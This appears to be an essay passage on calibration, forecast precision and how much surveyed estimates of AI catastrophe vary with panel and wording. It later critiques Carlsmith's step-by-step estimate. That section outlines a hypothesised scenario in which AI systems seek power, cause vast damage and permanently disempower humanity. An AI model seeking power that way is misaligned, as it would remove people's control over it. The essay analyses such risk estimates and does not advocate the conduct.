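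The crate of 36 weighted dice shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing the probability. A woman who knows the inventory and says "20 percent" about each die she picks will see red on about 20 percent of the rolls. She knows that 20 percent is the probability given her evidence, although it is the wrong figure for most of the individual dice. Someone who says "20 percent" every time because 2 is her lucky number would be just as well calibrated, but wouldn't know the probability in either sense.

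Poor calibration, on the other hand, is a reason to doubt that someone's estimates are safe. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 national security officials, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. They were even more overconfident about future events. The average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by saying 50 percent every time.

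Overconfident people would be more accurate if they gave probabilities closer to 50 percent, and 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement. Having some of them spend two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence improved their average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

But we can't use the same figures to correct a different kind of estimate, such as by raising an official's 10 percent for a catastrophe to 32 percent. In the survey, 32 percent of the statements rated at 10 percent were true, but that figure depends on which statements were included. A survey of wild conspiracy theories would have given a much lower one.

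### Adding noise instead of rounding

Rounding is a clumsy way to measure precision, because the result depends on where the bins begin and end. With only a few forecasts, it can also improve the score by accident, for instance by rounding 75 percent to 77 percent for an event that happened. Forecasters writing online have discussed instead adding random noise to a set of forecasts to see how much it takes to make the score noticeably worse. Even a little noise should worsen a precise forecaster's score.

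The method adds the noise to the *log-odds* of each forecast, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because equal steps on the percentage scale can be misleading. On the log-odds scale, going from 0.1 to 1 percent is about as big a step as going from 20 to 72 percent. In a trial with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and two public websites, the logarithmic score worsened by the chosen limit of 0.01 once the noise was between 1.2 and 1.5 units wide.

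Critics objected that the limit is arbitrary, and that it's unclear how the results would differ for perfectly calibrated forecasts. One critic imagined an urn with 17 red marbles among 52. Alice has counted them and says that the chance of drawing red is 32.69230769 percent. Bob picks the same figure arbitrarily. Their forecasts must score as equally precise on any test based only on forecasts and outcomes, although only Alice has a reason to give so many digits.

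The result of the noise test doesn't depend on the outcomes at all. This problem is more serious than the one in Bob's example, which can seem unfair because he would surely do worse on other urns. For example, adding noise that is equally likely to double or halve the odds changes a forecast of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, to 33.3 or 11.1 percent. The average logarithmic penalty rises by 0.039 whether the event happens (from 1.609 to 1.648) or not (from 0.223 to 0.262).

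The same is true of any forecast, as long as the noise averages zero in log-odds. Someone who says 20 percent about everything reaches the limit of 0.01 when the noise is about 1.2 units wide, whether their events happen 20 percent or 90 percent of the time. The test measures how close the forecasts are to 0 or 100 percent, which is not directly connected to their precision.

Rounding doesn't have this defect. The rounding error depends on the forecast, so the term 2*e*(*p* − *o*) can be negative on average when the digits are noise. Rounding can therefore improve bad forecasts, which counts in its favour as a test.

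### When people estimate in numbers

The rounding study compares people's numbers with coarser versions of the same numbers, so it can't show what they would have said if they had been thinking in words from the start. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this by randomly assigning people to use either percentages or a list of seven terms. National security officials and a larger group from an online survey platform judged 35 statements, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014.

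To compare the groups fairly, the analysis converted both kinds of answer to the same seven values. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used words. The gap shrinks to 6 percent if the words are instead given values from earlier research on how people interpret them. The officials who used numbers gave answers farther from 50 percent, by 26 points on average compared with 19, and this excess certainty accounted for the gap. The gap was largest among the least accurate people, and there was no significant difference among those with better than median scores.

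So asking for numbers can make careless forecasters worse, even though rounding good forecasters' numbers loses information. The two results are compatible because an unjustified 97 percent is too high, and rounding it to 100 would not help.

A second experiment in the same paper tested how estimates affect the people who receive them. Some officials read that a hostage rescue was "likely" to find the hostages, and others read that the chance was 65 percent. The other risks were also described in words for the first group and in numbers for the second. In a sample of 199 officials, numbers lowered average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. This goes against the expectation that numbers create a false impression of rigour and encourage rash decisions. In the other sample of officials, the overall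 effect on support across three scenarios was small and not statistically significant. It isn't clear whether the extra caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from a dislike of numbers.

### Rare events decades away

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues checked whether the benefit of precision came only from easy questions that were about to close. They separated out very confident forecasts made in the last two weeks, divided the rest into three groups by how much time was left, and found that rounding caused broadly similar losses in each. But they note that they can't tell from their data whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead.

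There are reasons to expect precision to help less in forecasts of catastrophes 50 or more years ahead. When a question closes within months, forecasters can often start from the current situation and estimate how much could change before the deadline. They can also learn from hundreds of results, which the tournament needed to identify the superforecasters. Nobody has a comparable record for such distant catastrophes, so we can't identify the people whose forecasts would become less accurate if rounded.

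The problem is worse for rare events. Suppose we wanted to test whether forecasters can tell risks of 0.1 percent from risks of 1 percent. Among 1,000 separate events of each kind, we would expect about one of the 0.1 percent events to happen and about ten of the 1 percent events. Even if there were that many independent questions about global catastrophes this century, we would have to wait until 2100 for the answers.

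The argument for keeping the digit in 23 percent assumed that the true values are centred on 23 when the forecaster says 23. We can test this with repeated questions but not with a single event. If the true value could be anywhere from 3 to 43 percent and the estimate is still centred correctly, rounding to 20 adds the same 0.0009 as before. But the forecaster's own error already adds about 0.013 on average, so the digit matters much less. If people who judge such risks consistently overestimate them by 10 points, rounding 23 down to 20 improves the estimate, while rounding 27 up to 30 makes it worse. We couldn't detect this bias without outcomes to check against.

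## How much estimates of AI catastrophe vary with who is asked and how

We can't check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against outcomes, but we can compare them with one another. If asking a different panel or slightly rewording the question changes the estimate a lot, a range like "10 to 30 percent" may be more precise than anyone can justify. A fair comparison must distinguish between the death of a large share of humanity, human extinction, and humans' loss of control over AI.

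### Mass death

Our speaker's 20 percent was the probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of the world's population before 2100. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put almost the same question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines the event as an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of it.

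The median expert on the panel put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A single overall estimate therefore also depends on how fast a person expects AI to progress. Suppose these are the only two possible futures and an expert accepts both medians. If the expert thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely, their overall estimate should be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6 percent. If they think it is 60 percent likely, it should be 6.8 percent. Two people can thus agree on how dangerous each future would be and still give different overall estimates.

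The speaker's 20 percent is twice the median expert's estimate, even in a scenario of rapid progress. But a median doesn't show how far apart the experts' estimates were or how unsure each expert was, so we can't infer anyone's margin for error from it.

Estimates depend heavily on the size of the disaster. The same panel estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the median member of the public at 35 percent.

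Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a threshold between these two. In late 2025 they questioned 272 experts over three rounds, so that the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. An outcome was "catastrophic" if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the experts' average probability of such an outcome within five years was 21.5 percent if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 12 percent if they took pragmatic precautions.

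The first of these figures is for an event with a much lower threshold, so it supports the speaker less than it appears to. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, but a million deaths would be enough for this figure, as would the financial loss with no deaths.

Saeri and his co-authors give a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for the average estimate of 21.5 percent. The interval describes how much that average might have differed if other experts of the same kind had taken part, and isn't a margin for error. Adding experts would narrow it without improving anybody's judgment.

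### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

The most quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It set no deadline and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power to shape events. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median was 5 percent, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

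Other researchers in the survey saw one of two similar questions instead, one of which had a limit of a hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), the organisers assigned the versions at random, and each had a median of 5 or 10 percent. Medians can jump when many people give round numbers, so this doubling may reflect only a small difference in the answers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If that share is above half, the median must be at least 10 percent, but if it is just below half, the median can still be 5 percent.

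Wording had a much larger effect on the researchers' dates for advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two questions from the 2023 survey. The median researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2047. For the "full automation of labor", the median date was more than 69 years later, which puts it after 2100. An estimate for this century would differ greatly depending on which date it was based on.

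Who is asked can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same extinction question as the AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent for the researchers. Several things could explain the gap. People worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event. The Harvard version also asked about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

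Individual researchers' estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The two estimates may be compatible, since someone who thinks a slowdown is likely could accept both.

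### Loss of control

People tend to think that losing control of AI, which need not kill anybody, is more likely than extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025. In it, 63 percent said it was "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 percent said the same about AI destroying humanity. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, and one person's "somewhat likely" might mean 30 percent and another's 70.

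The Institute for Security and Technology questioned 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers between April and July 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the institute's summary that over half put the risk of a potential catastrophe from loss of control at or above the level they would accept. We can't infer from this how high they think the risk is, because someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk and someone who would accept a 10 percent risk could both give that answer.

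### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. They received background information, including earlier estimates, then wrote down their reasons and debated in teams. The organisers rewarded them for persuading others and for understanding what others thought.

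The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. These figures are easily confused with those for all causes together, which are higher. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among experts, and that the median probability of a catastrophe was 9 percent among superforecasters and 20 percent among experts.

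Because the institute used almost the same threshold for mass deaths in 2022 and 2026, we can compare the medians.

| Median probability that AI kills over 10 percent of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01 percent | 0.73 percent | 2.13 percent |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
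| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The experts of 2022 gave a higher figure for 2100 than the experts of 2026 gave even assuming rapid progress, although AI had improved greatly in those four years. The two groups were made up of different people, so the difference doesn't show that anyone became less worried. Only 29 AI experts answered the tournament's question about extinction, so few that a handful of different recruits could have moved the median.

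Despite the rewards, the participants hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, at 20 percent. The "skeptical" group put it at 0.12 percent, lower by a factor of 167. For the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were 32 and 1 percent, a factor of 32. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence of how far apart experts usually are.

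### Points and powers of ten

Probabilities of 0.001 percent and 0.1 percent look almost identical when compared in percentage points. On a *logarithmic* scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten, they are two steps apart, as are 1 percent and 100 percent.

The AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament disagreed most about the near future if the gap is measured as a ratio, but most about the distant future if it is measured in percentage points. The median expert put the probability of AI extinction by 2030 at 0.02 percent, 200 times the median superforecaster's 0.0001 percent. For 2100 the ratio was only about 8, but the gap was 2.62 percentage points, compared with about 0.02 for 2030.

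Estimates within each group differed by much larger factors than the group medians did. The blogger titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance by 2100, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

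A few extreme answers account for much of this spread. With two outliers removed, the 29 AI experts' estimates for 2100 lie between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, a factor of a thousand or less. If we combine the experts and superforecasters, leave out everyone who said exactly zero, and drop the top and bottom 5 percent of the rest, the estimates run from about 1 in a million to 37 percent. That is still a factor of roughly 400,000, but it is far below 100 billion.

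Seven people said exactly zero. They may have thought extinction impossible or rounded down a small number. A logarithmic scale can't include zero, so an analyst has to either leave these answers out, which may understate the spread, or replace them with a tiny number, which can make the spread arbitrarily large. The median is a safer guide because it stays the same whether the lowest answer is zero or one in a trillion.

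The disagreement among the lowest estimates makes no difference to some coarse claims. Half the superforecasters gave figures of 0.38 percent or less. Those figures differed by many powers of ten but by no more than 0.38 percentage points, and all of them put the probability below 1 percent.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, which led to the clearest evidence that the form of a question can change the answer. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 2 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5 percent for extinction from any cause, fairly close to the experts' 3 and 6 percent.

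In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample read examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimate was now 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | First divided by second |
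|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2 percent | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5 percent | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

Later accounts sometimes mix up the figures for all causes with those for AI. titotal's essay quotes all four medians correctly but then compares the 5 percent for all causes with the 1 in 30 million for AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) mentions a factor of 750,000, which is correct for all causes but not for AI.

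Titotal attributes the difference to *anchoring*, people's tendency to base an uncertain estimate on whatever number they have just seen. The lightning example and the phrase "1 in X" both bring very rare events to mind. But percentages can also act as an anchor, since the ones people meet in daily life are nearly always between 1 and 100. So the experiment shows that at least one of the answers is wrong by a very large factor, but not which one. And because it changed both the examples and the format, it can't show how much each contributed.

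The probability of extinction was the same under both formats, so the difference in answers is variation in people's judgment, unless one format gave them a better reason for their answer. Someone could argue that the lightning example did this by reminding people how small a probability can be. The margin of error needed to allow for this variation depends on the true probability. If the true probability of extinction from AI is 2 percent or less, both medians are within 2 points of it, so a claim with a margin of 2 points is true whichever format people use. If the true probability is 20 percent, the second median is 20 points too low, and the claim needs a margin of 20 points.

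In a world of 8 billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A margin of two percentage points covers both estimates, but anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know which is closer to the truth.

The medians don't show how much any one respondent changed their answer. The respondents were also members of the public, and specialists who have thought about extinction for years may be harder to sway. The researchers' answers of 5 and 10 percent don't show whether this is true, because none of the three versions of their question combined examples of rare events with a "1 in X" format.

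### Checking the near-term forecasts

The tournament's participants also made forecasts for the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute later compared these with events in a follow-up study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). If the most accurate participants had all given similar long-run estimates, that would have been some reason to prefer their estimates.

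The institute found no meaningful relationship between how accurate the experts' near-term forecasts were and how high they put the long-run risk. The people most worried about AI and the sceptics had made very similar near-term predictions, as had the experts and the superforecasters as groups. Their record over the first three years therefore gives no reason to prefer the experts' 3 percent to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, or the reverse. A pattern appeared only among the public, where more accurate people tended to give lower estimates of extinction.

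Forecasters who are very worried about AI can be accurate about the near future. Three-quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on tests of AI's ability to do AI research. That is a reason to take their views on the speed of progress seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right about extinction, since somebody could predict test scores perfectly and still be wrong about whether people will keep powerful systems under control.

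### Disagreement and one person's margin

If our speaker could easily have given any of the surveyed researchers' answers, which range from 0 to 70 percent, the speaker's margin for error would have to be at least half that range, or 35 points, and the speaker could then know hardly anything about the probability of catastrophe.

But the researchers differ in what they have read, how long they have thought about the risk and how they understood the question. Someone who has studied the arguments for months might give nearly the same answer every time, however much other people disagree. A careful person's estimates may still vary more than they expect, particularly if they multiply several probabilities together. Suppose a forecaster thinks catastrophe requires five separate steps, and could easily have given each a probability of either 60 or 80 percent. Choosing 60 percent for every step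 would give a final estimate of 8 percent, while choosing 80 percent would give 33 percent.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts across all the questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Looking only at disagreement would therefore underestimate the group's uncertainty. An expert's own uncertainty here means how widely they spread their forecast over the possible outcomes, not how much the forecast would change if they were asked again.

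For repeated answers from the same respondent, we have to rely on AI models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 models the question researchers were asked in 2023, five times at each setting. The median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models gave averages from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, compared with 23 for the researchers.

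Single answers were less steady than these averages. According to Kauk's figures, stable differences between models and their settings explained 54 percent of the variation in single answers. The other 46 percent came from asking the same model again at the same setting. Given the spread between models, this implies that one model's answers typically had a standard deviation of roughly 4 percentage points around its own average. A model that averaged 10 percent could easily have answered 6 or 14. We can't apply this figure to people, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. But it shows that a confident answer of "10 percent" can come from a process that would often have given a different number.

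The close agreement between the models doesn't show that they are nearly right. Kauk thinks they probably echo what people have written about AI risk, including published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar. Newer models also agree more closely. Estimates from models released before March 5, 2026 had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, compared with 3.4 for later models, although the later estimates were no higher or lower on average. The later models may have drawn on more of the same material.

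People can share an error in the same way. Titotal imagines that a prominent thinker guesses 5 percent for some new danger. A few colleagues remember the number and give similar ones, and soon everybody regards 5 percent as the moderate view. If the thinker had said 0.1 percent, that might have become the moderate view instead. A later survey would find that the experts agree closely, but their answers would not show that most of them were copying one guess.

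A more direct way to measure how much a forecaster's answers vary would be to ask the same question twice, once for a percentage and once for "1 in X", with enough time between for the forecaster to forget the first answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to repeat questions to its panel. In its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), panelists answered a question about AI's overall effect on society that they had first answered in the summer of 2025. But AI changed a great deal in that year, so a panelist who gave a different answer may have been responding to new evidence.

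## Which coarse claims about AI catastrophe could be known

Estimates of AI risk change a lot with the panel and the wording, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use them at all. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by citing past frequencies, deducing the probability from a reliable model, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgment. In their view, none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have responded to each point.

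### Frequencies, models and judgment

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it might vary by only about 20 percent. People have proposed comparing extinction caused by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

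Forecasters answer that many serious risks have no good comparison class. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, yet governments still have to judge whether another war might turn nuclear. They can make some progress by asking how a particular event would change the odds. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of disaster without large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to work with contested probabilities from expert judgment, because doing nothing is also a choice. These arguments are a good defence of making estimates, but they don't show that the estimates have a narrow margin for error.

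Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models can estimate the risk from asteroids. Scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. With AI, the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it. Some models assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control.

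Forecasters reply that everyone who takes a position on AI relies on some model, stated or not. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, so forecasters ask them by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One of their readers objected that such policies should also help if the risk is high. These replies show that Narayanan and Kapoor also need some coarse claims about the risk, but they don't answer the complaint about exact figures.

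That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a good track record is no reason to trust someone's judgment about very rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the other forecaster had the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take around a trillion. So nobody would notice from the scores if a forecaster habitually said 1 percent when the true probability was one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who forecast AI risk overestimate it, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting.

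Among the experts in the 2022 tournament, near-term accuracy gave no reason to prefer one long-run estimate to another. This weakens the forecasters' reply that results on near-term questions still show who understands the technology. Their better reply is that writing down numbers exposes mistakes that someone who only called the risk "negligible" might never notice. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid. If the sceptic thinks such an attack is 1 percent likely, these figures can't all be right, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total.

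Narayanan and Kapoor also apply a stricter standard than knowledge. They hold that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Somebody might know that the risk from AI is above 1 percent without being able to justify a law by it, just as a witness may know who committed a crime without being able to prove it to a jury.

Their later work depends less on this dispute. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI with electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They want to make society more resilient and to test AI on long, messy tasks, which could give early warning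 if it begins to automate AI research. Neither proposal requires a probability of catastrophe, though both assume that the dangers are serious enough to prepare for.

### Errors that multiply

Some forecasters try to justify their judgment by dividing it into steps. The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

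| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65 percent |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80 percent |
| It is much harder to build such AI safely than to build unsafe versions that people would still want to use | 40 percent |
| Some of these systems seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent |
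| This goes far enough to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40 percent |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

The product is 5.1 percent. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, he still put the probability that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits. The event he estimated also differs from our speaker's, because it includes futures in which nobody dies and leaves out other kinds of AI disaster.

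Small errors in the steps can produce a large error in the product. Suppose an estimate of 5 percent comes from six steps, and each step is uncertain by a factor of 1.5. This means that an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the step's probability by 1.5. When we multiply the steps, the logarithms of their errors add up. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and two standard deviations for the whole product come to a factor of

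exp(2 × √6 × ln 1.5) ≈ 7.3.

Dividing and multiplying 5 percent by 7.3 gives a range from about 0.7 to 36 percent.

If the errors aren't independent, they may not cancel. Someone who is generally gloomy about AI may overestimate every step. If all six steps are wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the true value could be as low as 0.4 percent or as high as 57 percent. Independent errors of the same typical size would usually leave it between 1.9 and 13.5 percent. Errors can also offset each other, for instance if a forecaster overestimates how hard it is to make AI safe but underestimates how careless people will be in using it. (A factor of 1.5 is also too much for some steps. Carlsmith's 80 and 95 percent can't rise by half, so if all his figures were too low by up to that factor, his product would rise only to 34 percent.)

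Forecasters can also easily misjudge how the steps affect one another. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. Titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to overlook the connections between stages. A candidate who has survived several stages has shown strengths that will help in the next. Chances of 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90 percent would have given Trump a nearly 14 percent chance overall. Carlsmith's method allows for such connections, but to judge the sixth step he had to imagine a world where five unprecedented things had already happened.

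People with high estimates often reject this kind of chain because they think catastrophe can happen in many ways and humanity has to avoid all of them. If there are five separate dangers and we have an 87 percent chance of escaping each, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.87⁵, or 50 percent. This estimate is fragile too. It falls to 23 percent if the chance of escaping each danger is 95 percent, and rises to 67 percent if that chance is 80 percent.

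A survey of 42 people from online communities concerned with AI shows how much the estimate depends on the way the steps are combined. The respondents gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed advanced AI would arrive. Averaging the answers for each step and multiplying the averages gave 18.7 percent. The analyst who ran the survey then used a method from earlier research on how many alien civilizations there are. He picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, while around 5 percent of them were above 50 percent. One very low answer made a product tiny, and high answers to the other steps couldn't make up for it, because no probability exceeds 100 percent.

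The analyst concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and summarized the results as 1.6 percent. He got this figure from the geometric mean of the odds, which averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. The ordinary average was nearly 10 percent. Critics pointed out that the ordinary average is the right one for betting. Suppose a die is equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance of landing on red. The evidential probability of red is 25 percent, but the analyst's method would give 9 percent.

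Another objection was that the analyst combined different people's answers as if each person's answers to different steps were unrelated. If one person gives 10 percent for each of six steps and another gives 99 percent, their totals are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If each step is instead drawn at random from either person, the products average 2.6 percent. The analyst found too little correlation in the survey to worry him, and he thought the general pattern would hold even with some correlation.

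His conclusion is compatible with a much higher evidential probability. A woman could blindly pick a die from a crate where most dice had a chance of red below 3 percent and a few had a very high one. She could truly say that her die's chance of red was probably below 3 percent, though the probability of red on her evidence might still be 10 percent. But nobody knows that the possible chances of AI catastrophe are distributed like the products of these 42 people's estimates. The survey is better evidence of how much the judgment varies, because the same answers produced 1.6, 10 or 18.7 percent depending on the averaging method.

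### When the argument itself may be wrong

Carlsmith's chain might also be missing a step or have the wrong form. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that this kind of mistake matters most for very low estimates. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million gives the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

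P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*).

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is unsound, and that the risk is 1 percent if it is. The second part of the sum is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and the first part adds less than one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a hundred times the report's estimate. It would be near one in a million only if the chance of a flaw were about 1 in 10,000 or less.

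Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, though many were rounding or copying mistakes. Some claims about risk go far beyond what this record could support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing the dangers of particle colliders spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

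A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about two in a million. But arguments that AI is safe may share assumptions, such as slow progress, and could then fail together.

Very high estimates have the same weakness. If an argument for a 99.9 percent risk of catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 20 percent if it were, the overall risk is about 92 percent. A small chance of a flaw makes little difference to a moderate estimate.

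The formula doesn't set a minimum for the risk, however, because somebody still has to estimate what the risk would be if the argument failed. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to people who assume that this figure must be about 1 percent. He would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Countless strong claims about the future compete with one another, so most of them must be very improbable. He thinks that claims of a large near-term risk from AI also start out implausible, and that nobody has given enough evidence for them.

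The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticizes, replies that he was only explaining how small probabilities of enormous stakes affect a decision, and that his 1 percent was an illustration. He also thinks it is absurd to give the carols as much credence as the hypotheses he was discussing. Titotal gives an everyday example of the mistake that worries Thorstad. A man who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is within 50 years. He says 5 percent because he thinks anything lower would be overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

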